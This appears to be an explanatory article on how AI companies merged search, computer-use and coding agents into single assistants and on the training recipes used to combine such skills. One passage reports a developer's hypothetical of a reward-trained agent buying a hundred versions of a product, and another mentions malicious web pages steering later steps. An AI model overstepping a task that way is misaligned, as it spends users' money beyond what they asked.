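# Merging web search, computer use and reasoning into one general AI agent: design and safety

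## From separate products to one assistant

A general AI agent is an AI system that can search the web, operate a computer, run code and reason about a problem within one task. In early 2025, AI companies still sold these abilities separately. One product read the web and wrote reports, another clicked through websites, and programmers had separate tools. By September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had each combined their chatbot with their agent for office work.

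The user describes a job and the assistant works out which abilities the job needs. It is hard to say whether this is a good design. An agent that has every tool can carry what it learns at one step into the next without a person copying it across, but this also means that a mistake or a malicious web page at one step can affect everything that follows.

### Models, tools and agents

Engineers make a language model by training a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Given a prompt, the model writes a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Further training makes the continuation a useful reply. A reasoning model is also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with mathematics, code and planning but takes more time and tokens. On its own, either kind of model only produces output for someone to read.

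A tool is software that the model can call, such as a search engine, a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a program that searches a calendar. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads before writing its next step. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many such steps. The harness is the software around the model that runs the steps and gives the model its tools, files, memory and permissions. The same model can become quite different products in different harnesses.

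In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to look at their calendar and brief them on upcoming client meetings, using recent news. The model chooses which tool to use at each step without being told. It first writes a request to the calendar tool, and the harness returns a list of meetings. The model then writes a search for each client, opens some of the results, perhaps searches again if it finds little news, and drafts the briefing.

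In computer use, the harness sends the model an image of the screen, and the model replies with a click or keystrokes. This is slower than connecting directly to a program, but it works on software and websites built only for people.

The line between a chatbot and an agent is blurry in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, treated ChatGPT as the conversational product and Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, as the agentic one. It found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns included a call to an external tool.

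### Operator and deep research

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and deep research in February. Each agent was built for one kind of task. Operator relied on computer use to scroll, click and type in a web browser. Deep research searched the web, read what it found and wrote a long report.

Operator and deep research each lacked roughly what the other had. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that Operator could not analyse material in depth or write a detailed report, while deep research could not use a website's controls to refine its results or reach anything behind a login. Someone comparing three insurance quotes that each required an online form would have needed Operator for the forms and something else for the comparison. OpenAI also found that many of the requests users gave to Operator were better suited to deep research.

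Coding agents developed during the same period. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool, and Anthropic had a competing agent, Claude Code. Anthropic later added Claude Cowork, which does longer office tasks with a user's files and applications. Claude Code and Cowork were the first agent tools to attract many people who do not write code, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

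### The mergers of 2025 and 2026

The first merger came on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. It combined Operator's control of websites with deep research's reading and writing, using one model that OpenAI had trained to do both. The model had a visual browser for clicking, a text browser for fast reading, a terminal and direct access to APIs. It could also read from connectors, which link to a user's accounts with services such as Gmail. The tools shared one virtual computer, so the agent could find a file with the text browser, download it, change it with a terminal command and view the result in the visual browser.

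OpenAI reported that its new agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, the company's own test of finding obscure facts on the web, which was 17.4 percentage points above deep research. The agent also beat the model behind Operator on WebArena, a test of completing tasks on websites. So the general agent outscored both specialized ones at tasks close to their specialties. But OpenAI had changed the model and the tools at the same time, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from merging and how much from a newer model. OpenAI said it would close Operator's site within weeks, but it kept deep research as a separate option because it gave longer, more detailed answers by default.

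By March 2026 the new agent had reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026). The same article, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, said OpenAI next planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas web browser, launched the year before, into a single desktop "superapp". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, wrote in an internal memo that spreading the company over too many apps had slowed it down. Anthropic already offered its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork in one desktop app.

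OpenAI combined its products in stages. In April it added Codex-powered agents that teams can build and share in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes one that prepares month-end journal entries and reconciliations for the company's own accountants. Colleagues can use it from ChatGPT or Slack.

The larger step came on 9 July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files and produces documents, spreadsheets, slides and small websites, working for hours at a time if necessary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced the same day that the Codex app had merged into a new ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser and computer use. OpenAI also said it would begin to retire Atlas, having applied what it learned from Atlas to the new browser features. The old desktop app remained available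 as ChatGPT Classic.

Anthropic merged its chatbot and Cowork in stages. In July 2026, the two began to share one home screen, with common projects and files, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. In August, the company joined their memories, so each could use what a user had told the other. This change did not include Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. On 16 September, Anthropic made everything Cowork does available from any conversation, "without choosing a mode first", according to its *Release notes* (2026). That change rolled out gradually, first to users on the paid Pro and Max plans.

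Other large companies have moved in the same direction. In December 2024, Google released a Deep Research feature for its Gemini assistant and Project Mariner, an experimental agent for the Chrome browser. In May 2025, it announced an agent mode for the Gemini app that would draw on Mariner. In June 2026, Microsoft was planning to combine GitHub Copilot (its coding assistant), its Copilot chat, a productivity tool also named Cowork and a new feature for automated workflows in one app. The target was the end of that summer, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*. Companies have also continued to add new products. Two weeks after Anthropic's merger, OpenAI introduced "dots", a line of personal agents, and users would soon be able to control several at once, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

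### Four levels of merging

"Merged" means different things in these announcements. Products can merge at four levels:

- **Interface:** the user reaches everything from one app or one text box.
- **Harness:** the same software runs the steps, with the same files, memory and permissions.
- **Tool set:** a single task can draw on every tool.
- **Model:** one trained network does all the kinds of work.

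Products can be unified at one level and separate at another. Two unrelated agents can share a text box, and several separate apps can run on the same model.

| Product | Interface | Harness | Tool set | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and deep research, early 2025 | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Inside ChatGPT, as a mode that the user picks | One virtual computer | One set for browsing, code and connectors | One |
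| ChatGPT desktop app, July 2026 | One app with three modes: Chat, Work and Codex | Work runs on Codex technology | One directory of plugins (OpenAI's newer name for connectors); browser and computer use on the desktop | GPT-5.6 for Work and for computer use in Codex |
| Claude, September 2026 | One conversation for chat and Cowork; Claude Code still a separate product | Cowork's abilities in every conversation, with one memory | Connectors and skills (reusable instructions) carry over | Anthropic's general models, with none reserved for Cowork |

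OpenAI's July 2026 app unified the underlying systems more than the interface. Work and Codex share much of their machinery, but users still have to choose between Chat, Work and Codex, and developers can set the app to open in Codex and give it the Codex icon. Anthropic removed the choice between chat and Cowork but left its coding agent out. The product menu beside Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* still lists Claude Code, Claude Security and Claude Science as separate products.

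The table also shows that deeper merging does not always win users. ChatGPT agent combined the tools and the model of the two products it replaced, almost a year before OpenAI's merged desktop app, but it was the one that people abandoned.

### Why the companies merged their products

Companies publicly say they are merging these products for convenience, so that users do not have to know which product suits a task or carry its context from one product to another. Users gave Operator tasks that were better suited to deep research, which suggests that the problem was real.

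Companies also have commercial reasons to merge their products, which would hold even if the merged agent worked no better. A single assistant gives a company a more direct relationship with its users and more of their time, and makes it easier to sell premium features as a bundle, as Nolan wrote in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (2026). It also appeals to businesses that want to control their employees' use of AI from one place. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the superapp was partly meant to persuade investors that OpenAI was more than a chatbot company. It was losing ground to Anthropic, which in May 2026 led Ramp's index of corporate spending for the first time, with 34.4% of US businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%. Simo had already told staff that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call".

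Merging these products increases computing use, because agents reread their material and call tools over many steps, each of which uses tokens. Nolan cites a study by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in which agentic coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat tasks. That ratio comes from coding and will not hold for every task, but it is fair to worry about waste. If the assistant handles an easy question with the process meant for hard ones, someone pays for the extra tokens. OpenAI meters ChatGPT Work the same way as Codex and differently from ordinary chat.

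It is also unclear whether businesses want an all-in-one assistant. Nolan reports that large companies have tended to distrust platforms that promise to do everything and to prefer software that fits their existing systems or their industry. Consumers in the United States and Europe are used to switching between specialised apps, and Western attempts to copy all-purpose Chinese apps such as WeChat have mostly failed. Thibault Sottiaux, who led Codex before OpenAI put him in charge of its core product, replied that the underlying technology "doesn't look that different" from one setting to another. He said the work in each case is to connect the right context and tools and then act with little risk.

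That may be true of the technology, but buyers care about fit and accountability as much as ability. The evidence so far is mixed. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, was the main reason Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index. Codex also began as a tool for programmers, but its use then spread well beyond them.

### Who uses the agents

Sottiaux told Nolan that Operator failed because it was early and the models were not ready. Operator made mistakes when it could act freely, so OpenAI often confined it to a restricted environment, which limited what it could do for users. He says newer models can handle many more tools, understand ambiguous instructions, and follow the user's intentions closely enough for OpenAI to give them wider permissions.

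A profile of Sottiaux, *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet*, extends the "too early" verdict to ChatGPT agent and adds a second cause, which is that most consumers, unlike engineers, could not think of much to automate. Better models should bring in users if unreliability was the problem, but they would not help people who had no use in mind. Sottiaux seems to accept some of this, since he expects to start people on small tasks and build up their confidence. He is also selling the successor, so it is more convenient for him to say that the technology was not ready before and now is.

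The Codex figures from June 2026 are a partial test. Johnston and colleagues measured what share of people active on ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex. It was 17.3% for business and enterprise accounts and under 1% for personal accounts, including free ones. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, up from roughly 40%.

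All three groups had access to Codex, so model quality cannot explain a gap that wide. Johnston and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, arguing that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, use should be similar wherever it is available. They point to differences in skills, access to files, managers' expectations and whether anyone has arranged to review the work. OpenAI's staff have no limits on their use and share tips with the people who build the product. Their 98% shows usage when nearly every obstacle is gone, so it is a poor forecast for an insurance office. The comparison does not refute Sottiaux, since weak models could well have caused Operator to fail in 2025, but it suggests that better models have not been enough for most individuals.

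The few individuals who use Codex use it heavily, as Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) observed. Codex produced 16.5% of the two products' output tokens for personal accounts and 63.3% for organisational accounts. Token counts can exaggerate how much agents are used, because agents write a lot before reaching an answer, but the tasks were also large by other measures. In a sample of individual Codex users, 25.6% had made at least one request that a language model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. OpenAI, in *How agents are transforming work* (2026), advises readers to treat these estimates as directional more than as exact measurements.

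Growth has been fastest among non-developers. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, their number rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations, from what must have been a tiny base. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the total at more than 5 million users a week, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software. As Constantin stresses, all these numbers come from the company that sells the product. David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania, who co-wrote the study, worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI.

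After the July launch, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reported that 21% of active users at what the company calls frontier firms used a plugin in a given week, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. Plugins are the main way for the assistant to reach a user's email, calendar and shared documents. In a given week, about nine in ten active users at a typical firm were therefore using the assistant without much of the context that the merger was meant to bring together.

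## Training one model to search, operate a computer and reason

A company can make a single model like the one behind ChatGPT agent in roughly three ways. It can train one model on every kind of task together. It can train a specialist model for each kind of task and have the specialists teach one new model. Or it can train the specialists and average their weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts.

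All three recipes usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt competes with the others. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, write the score of attempt $j$ as

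$$\hat{A}_j = r_j - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts, $r_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$, and $\hat{A}_j$ is its advantage, meaning how far it beat the group's average. Suppose an agent tries four times to book a table and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt, including any pointless clicks along the way, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the failures. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

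### One training run for everything

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent on all its tasks together. Team members Isa Fulford, Casey Chu and Edward Sun described the training in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. The team used the same reinforcement learning technique as for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They put all the agent's tools in one virtual machine, wrote hard tasks that needed them, and rewarded the model for finishing correctly and efficiently. They let the model experiment with the tools instead of telling it when to use each one.

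Sun gave the example of choosing a restaurant and booking a table. After training, the model would probably start by researching restaurants in the fast text browser. It would then switch to the visual browser to look at photos of the food and check for free tables, since availability often shows up only in a full browser.

This method needs tasks whose results the team can grade. Sun said that with such tasks, the team could train the model to do better fairly reliably. The team needed little data by the standards of pre-training, but it had to start with a model that already succeeded some of the time. Chu's group had spent two or three years getting a model to understand web pages well enough to complete basic tasks. OpenAI had first tried to train agents to use a mouse and keyboard around 2017, in a project called World of Bits. Chu attributed the progress since then to scale, and guessed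 that the training had grown by something like 100,000 times.

Keeping the training stable was one of the biggest difficulties. Deep research had used only browsing and Python, for which OpenAI had mature tools. The new agent needed a whole computer for every attempt. Sun spoke of setting up hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, all visiting the internet, while Chu guessed thousands. Websites went down or hit capacity limits, and training sometimes failed.

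An agent rewarded for finishing a task can also behave badly while doing it. Fulford imagined an agent that buys a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user likes one. Deep research could only read, so the problem was mostly new, and the team added safety training to address it.

Sun's main argument for a single model was that research, computer use and making slides have enough in common that practice at one helps with the others. He gave no numbers, but results from two companies give his argument some support. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, found that reinforcement learning on web search and software repair also improved its model's general tool use and its work in a terminal, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025). The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, the phone maker, trained a coding agent in about 120,000 environments and saw gains in other agent tasks, mathematics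 and general reasoning.

Transfer depends a lot on the skills, though. Wu and colleagues trained five specialists from the same model and tested each one on the others' subjects. Mathematics, science and code mostly helped each other. Training on mathematics raised a science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did. But training the smaller of their two models to follow detailed instructions lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points. This conflict is a problem for an office agent, which has to use tools and respect the user's restrictions in the same task.

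*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model built for a company's internal requests. Joint reinforcement learning on three kinds of task consistently made the model worse at following instructions. It earned rewards on the other tasks but followed exact constraints less closely, so the team trained three separate experts instead. NVIDIA, by contrast, trained Nemotron 3 Nano on mathematics, coding, structured output and tool use in one run. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) credits this approach with reducing forgetting, since no subject is missing from training for long.

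### Specialists as teachers

Specialists avoid these conflicts at first because each one trains alone. The conflicts come back when someone has to combine them.

For GLM-4.5, Z.ai trained three expert models, one each for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. The experts wrote answers for millions of samples, and Z.ai filtered out wrong answers, broken formats and tool sessions that did not end in the right state. It then fine-tuned one model on the rest, which is the simplest form of distillation. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3.2 in a similar way, then added a round of joint reinforcement learning.

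The weakness of this method is that the student trains only on the experts' own work. Suppose the student opens a wrong menu that the expert never opened. It has no example of how to recover, and each later step can take it further from its training examples. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) rejects the method for this reason, and argues that a model that has to work in every domain is the most vulnerable to this problem.

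In on-policy distillation, the student does the task itself and a teacher scores what it wrote. Xiaomi used this for MiMo-V2-Flash, in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a model on examples of many kinds of task, so that it has basic competence everywhere.
2. Train specialist teachers separately, mostly with reinforcement learning. Their subjects include search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.
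3. Give the student a prompt and let it respond. The teacher for that prompt's domain then scores every token of the response, and training adjusts the student.

The quantity that the third stage tries to make small is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{domain}_x}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

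- $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the loss, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights.
- $x$ is a prompt, drawn from the set of training prompts $\mathcal{D}$.
- $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the student's response, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student wrote before it.
- $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student gave to that token at that point. The dot in $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ stands for all the tokens it could have chosen.
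- $\pi_{\text{domain}_x}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the teacher for the prompt's domain gives to the same token.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the tokens that the student samples.

Suppose the student wrote a token it had given a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives that token 0.6, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the logarithm is about −2.3 and training makes it less likely. If they agree, the logarithm is zero and no change is needed. The whole expression is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It reaches its minimum of zero when the student matches the teacher.

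This method is attractive for long tasks because it gives the student much more feedback. The student gets a score at every token, whereas an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may work for an hour, get one score at the end, and need many attempts to discover which steps mattered.

But a student that copies its teacher perfectly has nothing more to learn from it. Xiaomi's answer was to add the ordinary reward back in:

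$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{domain}_x}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\, \hat{A}_{\text{ORM}}$$

Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the combined score for token $t$, $\hat{A}_{\text{ORM}}$ is the advantage from grading the finished result (ORM stands for outcome reward model), and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that advantage relative to the teacher's feedback.

The results from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* were mostly good:

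| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use in customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student's own earlier version) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (obscure facts on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

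The student matched its teachers in mathematics and tool use and came close in software repair, but on BrowseComp it closed less than a third of its gap to the search specialist. That result is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that this method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. The exception matters for a merged agent because BrowseComp is the benchmark in the table closest to what deep research did.

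One possible reason is that the search teacher had learned from examples, while the mathematics and coding teachers had learned through reinforcement learning. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports the same pattern with a small Qwen model as the student. The student recovered the skill of a finance teacher trained with reinforcement learning, but learned less well from tool-use and medical teachers that had been fine-tuned on examples. A teacher can only score what the student produces, and fine-tuning on examples may give the teacher habits that the student rarely produces.

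The method spread anyway. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its round of joint reinforcement learning entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, and reported that this largely avoided the losses it associates with joint training and with merging weights. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five teachers, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* twelve. Z.ai used a form of the method as the last step in *GLM-5* (2026), to limit the loss of abilities from earlier stages. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi applied the method to its next model, MiMo-V2.5, which takes in images as well as text, as an agent that works from screenshots must.

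The teams disagree about how many tokens a teacher needs to score at each position. For Motif 3, the teacher gave only the probability of the token the student wrote, and the training used no task reward. DeepSeek considers single-token scoring too noisy and prone to instability, so it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, more than 100,000 tokens, at every position. Storing all those probabilities would take too much space. Instead, DeepSeek saves each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

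Safety is one of the skills that the merged model has to keep. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts that serve as teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Each attempt is scored by only one of them, chosen by the kind of task. This avoids contradictory feedback, but it could also mean that the safety expert has little influence on tasks where the model uses tools. The developers would then be relying on caution learned in conversation to carry over to actions. Skills transferred unevenly in the tests by Wu and colleagues, so it would be unwise to assume that caution will carry over.

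### Averaging the weights

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took the cheapest route for its computer-use agent UI-TARS-2. It started several models from the same weights and trained each with reinforcement learning in a different environment, such as browsing for information, operating websites more broadly, or playing small games. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) then combines them as

$$\theta^{(\text{merge})} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \theta^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1,\quad \alpha_k \ge 0$$

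where $\theta^{(k)}$ is the full set of weights of specialist $k$, $\alpha_k$ is that specialist's share, and $\theta^{(\text{merge})}$ is the result. On tasks that mixed several domains, ByteDance found the merged model almost as good as the best specialist in each one, with no further training.

Averaging the weights of specialist models can combine their skills partly because the specialists share a starting point. Each one consists of the original weights plus a change. The specialists' shares in the average add up to one, so the result is the original weights plus a scaled-down version of every change. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they mostly do not cancel each other out.

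McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared merging with joint training on AppWorld, a test in which agents do chores across simulated apps. He trained one specialist on easy tasks, one on medium tasks, and a third model on both. The changes that training made to the two specialists had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. On 168 new tasks, the specialists, the models made by merging them, and the jointly trained model all completed between 12% and 16%, against 6.6% for the model they started from. The differences among the trained models were well within what chance could produce.

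This is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems, because a test with 168 tasks and such low scores could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The specialists also differed in the difficulty of their tasks rather than the kind of work. Some developers are sceptical of the method too. The KAT-Coder team chose distillation instead, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says that conventional merging often has a "see-saw effect", in which a gain in one domain causes a loss in another. *Aryabhata 2* warns that merged models can behave inconsistently and often need another round of alignment.

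Averaging may be more useful as a first step before distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) starts distillation from a student made by merging the specialists, because this brings the student closer to its teachers. *No Pain, More Gain* found that teachers did better when they continued text started by a merged student than text started by a fine-tuned one, even when the merged student was no better at the tasks.

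### The three recipes compared

Companies rarely publish how their recipe compares with the alternatives. The most useful comparison is from Wu and colleagues, who tried all three recipes with the same data and the same specialists. They used two open Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and five domains: mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. To make the merged version, they took 60% of each specialist's weight changes and added them to the original model's weights.

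| | Average score, 4B | Average score, 8B | Instruction following (IFBench), 4B | Tool use (BFCL v3), 4B | Total GPU-hours, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate specialists | 63.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 5,220 |
| Merged weights | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.0 | 71.8 | 5,220 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 62.3 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 71.3 | 3,042 |
| On-policy distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 72.4 | 5,960 |

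On average, a single model did about as well as five specialists. The three methods (joint training, weight merging and distillation) averaged within 1.4 points of each other, so none was clearly best overall. Results on individual tests differed more. Joint training beat the 8B mathematics specialist by about 7 points, because practice in science and code helped, but scored 9 points below the 4B instruction-following specialist. Weight merging was also weak at following instructions. Distillation stayed within 3 points of the specialists on every test. It clearly beat the other two methods on IFBench but was the weakest of the three in mathematics.

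Joint training takes the least compute if the specialist models do not exist yet. If they do, merging takes minutes and distillation adds 741 GPU-hours for the 4B model. With joint training, the mix of tasks also matters. Instruction following improved roughly in line with the number of instruction-following prompts the model saw, which made up 19% of the total. A company that trains one model on everything therefore affects which users get the better product when it chooses the training data.

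None of the three recipes gave the model entirely new abilities. Given 32 tries at each mathematics problem, the combined models solved about as many as the original model. Training mainly made the right answer more likely on the first try. This is still very useful in an agent, which often cannot undo its first try.

The advantage of on-policy distillation over simpler methods is still disputed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which well-tuned distillation on teachers' answers did just as well, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. Wu and colleagues tested tool use through written function calls, so their results do not cover clicking through a website or searching the open web. MiMo-V2-Flash's poor result on BrowseComp suggests that search may be harder to merge.

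### Generalists against specialists

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested training for computer use on a small scale. The researchers started from a 7-billion-weight version of UI-TARS and trained it to use five desktop programs: a code editor, an image editor, a media player, a word processor and presentation software. One model proposed increasingly difficult tasks, and another judged each step from the screenshots. The researchers then measured success on tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, and averaged the results of three runs.

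The starting model completed 11.3% of the tasks. Five specialists, each working only in its own program, completed 32.2%. A generalist trained directly on all five programs completed 30.6%. The researchers then fine-tuned one model on 3,500 successful sessions from the five specialists, and it completed 27.9%. They continued training it with reinforcement learning on all the programs. The resulting generalist completed 34.5% and beat the specialists in every program.

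Training a generalist directly did slightly worse than training specialists, but specialising first and then training a generalist did better than either. With two older training methods in the same study, generalists also scored below specialists, by 0.8 and 2.2 points. But the best generalist had an extra round of reinforcement learning on top of the specialists' training. That extra round may account for some of its 2.3-point lead over them, and the study has no specialists with the same extra training for comparison. The five programs also all involve the same kind of work. Learning both a word processor and presentation software is easier than learning both to write research reports and to fill in web forms.

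In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) combined tools in one agent without training a model. Their agent, OpenHands-Versa, extends the open-source coding agent OpenHands with a visual browser, a search service, a reader for files such as PDFs and slides, and regular prompts to plan. They tested it on GAIA (research questions that need the web and files), SWE-Bench Multimodal (repairing visual software) and The Agent Company (office work in a simulated firm).

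| Agent and model | GAIA | SWE-Bench Multimodal | The Agent Company, fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.21% | 31.72% | 26.29% |
| OpenHands-Versa, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.16% | 31.33% | 30.86% |
| OpenHands-Versa, Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.16% | 34.43% | 33.14% |

The first two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same model. With the new tools, its score rose 14 points on research questions and more than 4 on office work, and fell 0.4 points on software repair, which is probably noise. At least for these tasks, a coding agent could gain the other abilities without getting noticeably worse at coding.

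The paper's main claim, that a generalist matches or beats the leading specialists, is less well supported. Most of the specialists ran on older models. OpenHands-Versa with Claude Sonnet 4 beat the best specialised repair agent by 9 points, but that agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and plain OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet already beat it by 6 points. On GAIA, OpenHands-Versa led the best rival with published code by 1.3 points, while switching between search services moved its score by 7 points on a different set of GAIA questions. Soni and colleagues also left out agents that scored up to 77% on a GAIA leaderboard, because their makers had not published the details.

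### Separate models for thinking and for computer use

Even two styles of answering can be hard to combine in one model. Alibaba first released Qwen3 with both a thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode, which answers directly. In July 2025 it released them as separate models instead. Wu and colleagues happened to use one model from each period. Before any further training, the newer non-thinking model averaged 57.0 on their tests, while the older combined model, which was twice the size, averaged 42.0 in non-thinking mode. The newer model may also have improved for other reasons, so combining the modes may not explain the whole 15-point gap.

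Other companies continued to combine reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one model. Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 on examples with and without reasoning so that it would not reason at length about small talk. *DeepSeek-V4* describes one model with three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different levels, with different penalties for long answers, so the conflicting habits developed in separate training runs. It then distilled its specialists into the final model.

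Computer use has moved towards general models. By July 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 for it instead of a separate model like the one behind Operator. Developers of small open models still make specialised versions, with mixed benefits. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested four general models and six web or computer-use specialists on 65 imitation websites. The specialists averaged about 53% success at typing, against 45% for the general models, but 9% at dragging things across the screen, against 18%. The dragging scores are uncertain because there were few such tasks, and the models differed in age and design. The best general model completed 54.7% of the full tasks, and the best specialist, less than half its size, completed 53.1%.

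The researchers suspect that specialists practise whatever is common in their training tasks, and whole web tasks contain a lot of typing and very little dragging. When they trained a small general model on about 3,100 short exercises in individual skills, its success rate on single actions on unfamiliar websites rose by 24.9 percentage points. To carry this gain over to full tasks, they had to add a planner that broke each task into steps the model had practised.

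## How the agent chooses tools and reasoning effort

People often gave Operator requests like "Research this trip for me, then book it", as Casey Chu recalled in the Sequoia Capital podcast. The request doesn't name a tool, and no one tool is good at all of it. Suppose the user also wants a spreadsheet of prices and an entry in their calendar. An agent with ChatGPT agent's tools would probably do the job in five steps:

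| Step | Tool and reason | What it reads | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hotels and flights | Text browser, which gets through long pages quickly | Search results, reviews, hotel pages | A notes file with a shortlist and cancellation terms |
| Check prices for the dates | Visual browser, because many sites show live prices only in a full browser | The shortlist | Prices, added to the notes |
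| Compare the options | Terminal, because code adds up costs reliably | The notes | A spreadsheet |
| Book | Visual browser, because the booking form is made for people | The chosen row of the spreadsheet | A confirmation, saved as a file |
| Add the trip to the calendar | Connector, because one request replaces many clicks | Dates and address from the confirmation | A calendar entry |

The agent's tools share a virtual computer, so they can all read and change the same files, browser sessions and results. If a booking site requires a password, for example, the user takes over the browser and logs in, and the agent continues from the logged-in page.

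At each step, the model sees only its context, which is the text and images the harness sends it, and not the whole workspace. The context is limited in size. Edward Sun said ChatGPT agent could work past this limit by documenting what it was doing. For example, if the first hotel is full, the agent can reopen its notes and try the second.

When Cowork runs in the cloud, Anthropic saves the files that Cowork delivers but not its other working files, according to the company's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. A week later, a user would still have a spreadsheet that Cowork delivered but might not have the notes used to make it.

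The calendar step depends on what the connector can do. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent's connectors could look up free dates but not add an event. To add one, the user had to log in to the calendar's website so the agent could click through it. Connectors can now do more. In August 2026, Anthropic let Claude send emails in Gmail and manage files in Google Drive, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026).

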